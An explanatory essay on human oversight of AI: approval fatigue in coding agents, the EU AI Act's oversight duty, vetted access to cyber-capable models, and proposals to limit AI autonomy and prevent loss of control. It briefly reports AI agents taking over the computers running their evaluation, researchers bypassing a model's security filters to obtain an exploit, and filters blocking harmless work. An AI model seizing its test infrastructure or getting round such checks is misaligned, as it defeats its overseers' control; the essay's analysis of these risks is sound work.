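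The pattern holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small.

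These studies measure average performance, which isn't the same as safety. A pharmacist who slows everything down and sometimes rejects a correct dose could lower average performance and still stop a fatal dose. But human oversight helps in this way only if the person catches the worst errors, and neither the radiologists nor Tesla's drivers did so reliably.

### Approval fatigue

The best data on how people approve a machine's actions now comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

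According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips these requests. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless. If 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To judge how much approval improves safety, we need to know what share of the dangerous commands people catch.

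Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

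A separate classifier that automatically checks each action blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining its decision to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. The announcement doesn't report how often the check wrongly blocks safe commands, a rate needed for the reviewer calculation. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

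Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, but the contrast makes sense in Rich and Waters's terms. A plan describes what users will get, which they know about, but many users can't tell whether a single command is dangerous because that depends on how the machine works.

### Giving the person a better job

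If people are bad at approving a stream of small actions, designers can give them a different task. Shneiderman's argument that a system can combine high automation with high human control is largely about this.

Shneiderman compares four ways to give hospital patients pain relief. A simple drip gives everyone a fixed dose. A more automatic pump could choose the dose from sensor readings, but sensors can't measure the patient's pain. A third design lets the patient press a trigger for more and blocks doses that come too close together. Shneiderman prefers the fourth, in which the patient still presses the trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient's condition and prevents an overdose, and a control centre monitors hundreds of pumps for failures.

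In this design, the patient and the machine each do the part they are better at, instead of the patient reviewing the machine. This fits the evidence from the combination studies. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

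Shneiderman also gives Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, as an example of too much automation. The manual didn't describe the aircraft's automatic flight-control system, and Boeing hadn't trained pilots to override it, so they couldn't supervise it.

He concedes that his framework leaves open two of Bainbridge's problems, the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying alert when people rarely have to act. The pump avoids these problems because the patient is in constant contact with the thing being controlled, unlike someone who leaves an agent working overnight.

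Bainbridge proposed remedies for people who do have to monitor:

- Alarms should do the watching, since people can't.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.
- Operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.
- If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should stop itself.
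- If a failure would be too fast for a person, an automatic response has to handle it. If no reliable response exists and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Practice in handling failures costs money, and operators need more of it as the system improves because they see fewer failures on the job. A company that keeps a person in charge mainly to save money on testing has therefore probably misjudged the cost.

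Explanations are a less reliable remedy. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from them, but the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations therefore probably help when they make checking easier, for instance by pointing to the line in a patient's record that supports a diagnosis, and not when they merely sound convincing.

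People can also review a system's decisions after the fact. In Utah's acne pilot, doctors eventually check only a sample of the prescriptions, which can reveal a pattern of errors without requiring anyone to stay alert for every prescription. This suits harms that are small or reversible, but it would not help with a command that deletes the only copy of a database.

Companies could also test their reviewers regularly, as Anthropic did once, by inserting a fake error and seeing who notices. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Companies might avoid most of that loss of trust by using fake requests that never run and revealing them straight afterwards.

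### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union has written human oversight into law. European Commission's *Article 14*, from its online guide to the AI Act, sets out the duty for "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems for identifying people by their bodies and AI in some products that already need safety approval. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

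- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt if EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate.

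The duty doesn't apply yet. The main rules on high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers.

A system could easily meet parts of this duty on paper, as Tesla's Autopilot suggests. Drivers could override it at any moment, and the brake worked as a stop button. Making people aware of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal properly with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist 30 seconds per image can undermine the provider's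 instructions to stay alert.

Green (2021) made a broader criticism before the Act became law, after surveying 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid blame when something goes wrong. For example, if a caseworker had the power to overrule the computer, the agency can blame the caseworker for the mistake.

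Holding a named person responsible makes a system safer only if that person has a fair chance of preventing the harm. Otherwise, the company or agency that chose the system has less reason to fix it, and the person takes the blame for an error that most people in their place would have missed.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would then review that case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This still relies on human judgement, but unlike a driver with five seconds to brake, the people involved would have time to think and evidence to examine.

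Green's proposal would also be slower, and a review before adoption can't catch faults that appear later, as happened with the Epic sepsis model. But his demand for evidence doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal. Article 14 already says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the unfinished standards could require providers to measure how many of a system's errors its reviewers catch.

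## Does limiting who may use a system make it safer?

Instead of having a person approve each result, a company can limit who uses the system. Rich and Waters's bottom-up approach excluded end users as a side effect, because only programmers could understand the language. Companies now sometimes exclude them on purpose, because ordinary users may not be able to give the system the right information or judge its answer, and because a few users may want to cause harm.

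Improving the product usually does more to reduce the first problem than keeping the public out. Misuse is a stronger reason to restrict access, although restrictions mostly delay it.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

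The 1,298 British participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
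| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using a model | About as often as people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. So people did worse on this measure with a chatbot than without one, even though the chatbot could nearly always name a relevant condition itself.

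The transcripts show that information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later.

Users also struggled to recognise correct suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more than if users had picked from the suggestions at random.

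The models were partly at fault. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

When patients give incomplete accounts, doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new patients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Patients who don't know which symptoms matter can still answer questions about them, so a chatbot that asked good questions could get much of the missing information without an expert.

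The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models probably know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that will help real users. They also ran the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results were a poor predictor of how real people would do.

More recent systems still make serious mistakes even when user error isn't the cause. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test on written cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home.

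Letting only trained people use such systems doesn't guarantee that the users will benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right and those without one got 32.4%. But the physicians in the 2024 trial of written cases gained almost nothing from a model.

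### Where and when to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline.

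The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When someone asked Claude how to vote in a Michigan congressional district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its programming interface rather than the ordinary website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two methods and got similar results.

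Voters have little information to leave out, since a chatbot mainly needs their location, but they have difficulty judging its answer. In *Building AI products*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes asking ChatGPT about Indian visas just after spending an hour applying for one. He could see that most of its points were partly or completely wrong only because he had already done the work. A voter can check a deadline on the state's website, but then they don't need the chatbot. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to official election information less than half the time.

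Restricting voting questions to election officials would be pointless, because they already know the answers. Evans suggests building a product for a narrow domain, with a screen that makes clear what people can ask. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes one such product, a voter guide that drew on nonpartisan data from the website Ballotpedia. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide chose candidates closer to their policy preferences than people who used their usual sources. This shows that ordinary users can benefit from a well-designed system, though not that the guide got every deadline right.

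### People with no expert to ask

Barring the public from using a system protects people only if they turn to something better. The control group in the British study shows what many people would do without a chatbot. That group did at least as well as the people who were given one, so losing access to those 2024 models would have done them little harm. Even so, most people in every group chose the wrong response.

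The comparison might come out differently where doctors are scarce and web searches are less useful. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical chatbots for patients in Kenya, South Africa and India. The testers used simulated patients, based on real conversations, to find unsafe advice. They fixed the problems by adding rules to the model's instructions and changing how the surrounding software directed patients to care. In one Kenyan case, a chatbot sent a patient with vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The testers thought this was one level of urgency too low, while the project's clinical lead called it a miss.

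Simulated patients predicted real behaviour poorly in the British study, so these tests can't show how much the chatbots help. Measuring that would take a randomised trial among people who have no doctor nearby. Without such a trial, it would be rash to assume that these patients are safer with a chatbot or without one.

### How vetted access works

Misuse raises a different problem, because the users a company worries about most may be very good at using its system. Finding flaws in software is the clearest example, since it takes the same skill whether someone plans to repair the flaw or use it to break in.

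In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. The company instead gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software. Anthropic attributed the general-purpose model's skill at security to its general coding ability, so the danger was as hard to remove as in the drug-design model.

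OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request depends on who makes it. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published flaw, and may offer a tool that checks for the flaw instead. The same model writes the exploit and a practice target for a vetted security worker. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, will also run the exploit against a live system. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to refuse less and doesn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

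Anthropic's current scheme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main proof | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, business details for organisations, a description of the work | No default limit |
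| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Evidence of a security programme or testing record, background checks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test those systems, in-depth review with the US government | 25 |

Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. Members may use the access only on their own organisation's systems unless they get separate approval to serve customers. Extortion and mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier. Both companies also require members to secure their accounts, because anyone who steals an approved account bypasses the vetting.

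An identity check makes misuse easier to trace, which should deter people who have something to lose, but it can't reveal what somebody intends to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for the company's vetted users, says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The number of approved users matters as well. Suppose that each one has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing the account to a thief. This figure is invented, and real risks would vary a lot from person to person. The chance of at least one incident in a year among *n* users is:

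```
1 − 0.9999^n
```

If each vetted user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the system, the chance of at least one incident is about 1% for 100 users, 31% for 50 organisations with 75 users each, and over 99% for 50,000 users. Vetting alone can therefore make an incident unlikely only in a small group. In a large group, safety depends on noticing misuse quickly and on what the model still refuses to do.

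### What became of the restrictions

Anthropic soon widened access. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had filters to block risky security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the filters and got Fable to identify flaws and, in one case, to write an exploit.

On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

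Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, by Anthropic's count, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By November, Fable 5.2 was producing about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

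In August the company also began using Mythos 5 in a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, without giving the customer direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access because the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. The scanner takes what Rich and Waters call the narrow-domain approach, which allowed Anthropic to serve more people than it was willing to give direct access.

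Since October, individuals have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Within six months, Anthropic went from admitting about 50 chosen organisations to considering anyone with a paid plan, an identity document and relevant work. It aims to decide on applications in two days.

### Who gets left out

Vetting favours people who can easily prove who they are and what they do. A large bank can produce an audit report and a list of certified testers. A small testing firm without official accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of past work. A talented amateur can't get Red Team Access, and nobody on Anthropic's free plan can join the programme.

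In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Graham Helton compares the programme to the checks banks run on their customers, which flag anyone whose behaviour looks abnormal. Such checks are awkward for security researchers, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. Helton also thinks it is unclear whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to avoid liability for it.

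The confidentiality terms in the first partners' agreements with Anthropic gave them another advantage over everyone else. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, asked the company to reconsider the terms. In May Anthropic told partners they could share their findings with outsiders, and said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. The objection seems to have been fair, since a hospital outside the programme can't repair a flaw it hasn't heard about.

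AI use differs between countries mainly for reasons other than vetting. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Opening Mythos to everyone would do little to close that gap. But the June order shows that a government can suddenly cut off users abroad, including those who had done nothing wrong.

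### Who decides

A company that controls access to a powerful system decides who benefits from it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion", and it reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. After the June suspension, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Foreign hospitals and banks have no say in how that alignment is defined.

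Developers also decide who may inspect their models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that in September Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of a model for the first time. The institute tested the next version in November, but the September exclusion shows that its access depended on the company's consent.

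The best evidence that restricted access could concentrate power comes from models that nobody outside a company can use. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates that an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2 makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Faster research isn't the same as power over other people, but a company that keeps its best model to itself could pull further ahead of those who have to wait for it. Vetting outsiders doesn't prevent this, because the developer's own staff already have access.

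### How long a restriction lasts

Vetting stops working once someone publishes a comparable model's weights, because anyone can then run it without applying. In its launch statement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people who don't care about safety. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation), which Anthropic says it is trying to prevent.

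The most restricted model may already have only a small lead over more widely available ones. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, which the company sells more widely, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Both models' training data may have included some of these flaws, so the gap could be larger for unknown ones.

Restricting access can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay to repair their software. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that each round of checking the Firefox browser with newer Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results, so one round of repairs doesn't make a program safe from the next model. The delay helps Firefox because Mozilla repairs it and users install the updates, but it does much less for an old hospital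 system that nobody maintains.

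## Would limiting AI to narrow or supervised systems reduce the largest risks?

Restricting access to one company's model helps only until someone else offers a similar one. Narrow scope and human approval have the same weakness, because a careful developer can't stop a rival from building a general system that works without human approval. Whether people lose control of AI therefore depends on what all the leading developers build.

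Several researchers have proposed that all developers of the most capable systems give up generality, autonomy, or the idea of a single agent that does everything. If every developer complied, loss of control would probably become much less likely. The limits would do less to prevent misuse, and it is far from clear that every developer would comply.

### Aguirre's three-way intersection

The most detailed proposal is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. He breaks "artificial general intelligence" into three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He thinks the danger is greatest when a system has all three to a high degree. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.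 AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins as well as experts do, but does nothing else. He considers GPT-4 general but neither autonomous nor expert.

He argues that people couldn't control such a system, partly because it would work too fast. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. The staff would do about five months of work between one morning and the next, and the boss couldn't follow it. A superintelligent system, one far better than people at nearly everything, would also make plans too complex for anyone to check. He doesn't expect AI to stay at the human level, because companies would ask a system that matched expert AI researchers to design a better one.

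People might also hand over control voluntarily. If a company's AI makes better decisions than its managers, rival companies have to use AI too, and eventually no company can overrule its AI without falling behind.

Rich and Waters described a combination that nobody could build. Aguirre thinks developers will soon be able to build his, and wants governments to stop them. His plan has four parts:

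- **Reporting:** developers tell a regulator how much computing they use to train and run large models.
- **Caps:** nobody may put more than 10^27 arithmetic operations into a system, or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second.
- **Liability:** developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm, even if nobody can prove they were careless.
- **Licences:** the rules get stricter as a system gains more of the three properties.

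A computer running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in about 116 days. In March 2025 the total cap was higher than the computing used to produce any existing model. Companies have spent heavily on computing since then, so some models already in use might now exceed that cap.

The liability rule is meant to change what companies choose to build. The law already treats explosives in a similar way. A developer could escape it by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable, so dropping one property would save money. But no company could pay for the worst disasters, and Aguirre accepts that liability can't do the whole job. That is why he adds licences:

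| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
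| Above either computing cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned |

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

The Future of Life Institute has since sought wider support for limits of this kind. In March 2026 it announced a statement of principles from a coalition that included faith groups, trade unions and conservative media figures (Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. It also asks for off-switches, and independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. The declaration leaves out the computing caps and the three-property test, which probably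 made it easier to sign.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each do a bounded task, such as designing a part or looking for faults in the design. One of the services would be to develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover anything people want done without needing a single agent with its own long-term goals.

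Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing almost everything about the world, as Bar-Hillel's playpen example showed, and could become better than any human translator while still only translating. He therefore separates a system's knowledge from its task, and limits only the task.

Limiting AI to narrow or supervised systems should reduce the risk of losing control. A bounded task ends, so the system has little reason to gather money or computing power for later. Separate systems can propose plans, criticise them and test the results, which makes a bad plan less likely to be carried out. People choose the goals and can watch the effects from outside without approving every step.

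Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make a dangerous agent easier to build. He expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it. He has since accepted that language models weakened part of his argument, because they combine broad abilities in one system more easily than he had expected.

He still defends the main idea. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent summary of his essays, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and recommends structured workflows in place of autonomous agents. Today's products only partly fit this approach. Companies sell separate services for coding, translation and medical questions, but the same few general models often run all of them.

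### Scientist AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to keep AI systems general and intelligent but remove their agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes such a design, called Scientist AI. One part of the system produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability instead of a single confident answer.

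If a company asked whether a new drug would lower blood pressure, Scientist AI might put the chance at 70% and list the theories behind the estimate. It should have no preference about whether the company goes on to sell the drug. Bengio contrasts this with ordinary chatbots, which are trained to imitate people and then to win their approval. He says they could pick up human motives such as self-preservation, or a habit of telling people what they want to hear.

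Scientist AI could also act as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the chance that the action will cause serious harm and block it if the chance is too high. This would work much like the automatic check on Claude Code's commands, but with a model designed to have no interest in the outcome.

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A user can also turn a question-answering system into something like an agent by repeatedly asking "What should I do next?" and doing whatever it recommends. The user has to carry out each step unless somebody writes a short program to do it.

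The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not a working system, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to pursue it. He has signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so he evidently thinks legal limits are still needed even with a better design.

### Against full autonomy, and for expertise in one domain

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for a more modest limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and which steps to take. At the top, it writes and runs new code with no constraints from its user. They object only to developing this last kind.

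"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to people rise with each increase in a system's autonomy. One of its examples is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that some 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the warning with other systems. That check worked because they had separate evidence, which someone who approves an agent's commands often lacks.

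An incident at Hugging Face itself now supports their worry. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He sees two main differences: the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they weren't aiming for a complete takeover.

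In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI used the phrase "humanist superintelligence" for systems that outperform people on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and work within set limits. He rejected an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. The name is a little confusing because superintelligence usually means outperforming people at all tasks, so a system that was superb only at diagnosis wouldn't count. Mint's *Superintelligence is AI's next frontier*, an opinion piece that also calls for AI to put people first, uses this usual definition.

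It is also unclear how narrow these systems would be. Microsoft's experimental diagnostic system of 2025 coordinated general-purpose language models, so only the product was narrow. Suleyman's plans also included an AI companion for everyone, which would be hard to limit to one domain. He too signed the declaration in 2026, which commits him to more than his essay did.

| Proposal | What developers would give up | What they would keep | Why people should stay in control |
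|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's limits | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Any two of the three, under regulation | People can follow and stop each system |
| Drexler's services | A single agent that does everything | General ability, spread over many services | Tasks end, and separate systems check each other |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Broad knowledge and reasoning | The system isn't trying to achieve anything in the world |
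| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents without constraints | Agents that people constrain | People can still override the system |
| Humanist superintelligence | Open-ended scope and high autonomy | Better-than-human skill at chosen problems | Each system stays within its domain |

### Do tools turn into agents anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued against the idea of harmless tools in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument is that agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person, as tools that only make recommendations do. If a system finishes a job in one minute and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, approval makes the job take 11 times as long. If the next model needs only six seconds, the same approval makes the job take 101 times as long. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets better.

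His second argument is that agents learn better than tools. An agent can choose which experiments to run, which data to look at and which calculations to do, while a tool learns from whatever people give it. So a developer who wants to improve a tool has a reason to let it act.

The past decade has largely supported him. Chatbots that could only write text became agents that run code, and Anthropic has made the automatic check the default in Claude Code because people approved nearly everything it asked to do. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists the cases where people would want agents among the questions Drexler says little about.

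Drexler's partial answer is that people can guide a fast process from outside it. An engineer has to approve a finished bridge design, for example, but not each calculation in it. Drexler also expects competition to give companies little reason to hand AI strategic decisions, such as what to build and why, because those rarely need an answer within seconds. His argument seems right for bridge design but less so for cyber defence or trading on a stock exchange, where an hour's delay is too long.

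Gwern's argument is about what companies will do if nothing stops them, but laws can reduce profitable behavior, as they do with pollution. Aguirre's liability rule is meant to make the agent more expensive than the tool. It would work as long as the extra cost exceeded the value of a hundredfold gain in speed, which for some jobs would require a very large fine.

### Can narrow services add up to a general agent?

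Narrow services can combine to do general work, and Drexler's plan intends them to. For risk, it matters whether the collection behaves like one agent. For example, one service might suggest research projects, another might write code, and a third might run the code and report the result. A few lines of ordinary software could pass each output to the next service and then start again, which would make the combined system an autonomous researcher even though none of the three services is one.

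Aguirre allows combinations if people can understand and control the whole. A company couldn't avoid his computing cap by splitting a giant system into small pieces, because the total for an answer includes every model that helped to produce it. If a small model learned from a large one's answers, the large model's training counts as well. The company could still build a very autonomous system from pieces that stayed below the cap, but it would then have to satisfy the licence rules.

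Drexler relies on the components checking each other, which works only if they make different mistakes. If three critics each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their errors are independent, one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three. If the critics are copies of the same model and miss the same plans, one in ten does. Using different models, or the same model with different training and information, should help. But independence is hard to get when the market has only a handful of leading general models.

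Drexler treats this as an open problem. He warns that linked services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that some people will deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Will rivals hold back?

The most serious objection to limiting AI to narrow or supervised systems is competition. A company that gives up general agents can lose customers to another company, and a country that gives them up may fall behind in science and weapons. Each might refuse to stop first, even if it would prefer that everyone stopped.

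Aguirre replies that the prize is an illusion. In a later paper, *Control Inversion*, he argues that increasingly autonomous AI will absorb power from people instead of giving it to them, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*. Whoever wins the race would then lose control of the winning system.

A government that expects to control its own superintelligence wants to build it first, whatever its rival does. If it expected to lose control instead, it would gain nothing from being first, because the disaster would be the same whoever built the system. But it would also gain little from stopping alone, because its rival's system would be just as dangerous. So even if all governments expected to lose control, they would still need an agreement and some way to know that the others were keeping it.

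Aguirre thinks the chips make this possible. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of those chips. Manufacturers could build in locks that limit how many chips can work together, or that switch a chip off unless it regularly gets new permission. They could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 3,000 km in ten milliseconds, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 1,500 km away.

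His plan starts with the US asking companies to pause the largest training runs, a request it could withdraw if other countries refused to follow. American licensing would come next, and then a treaty among the countries that make advanced chips, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes a treaty, which would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using current AI.

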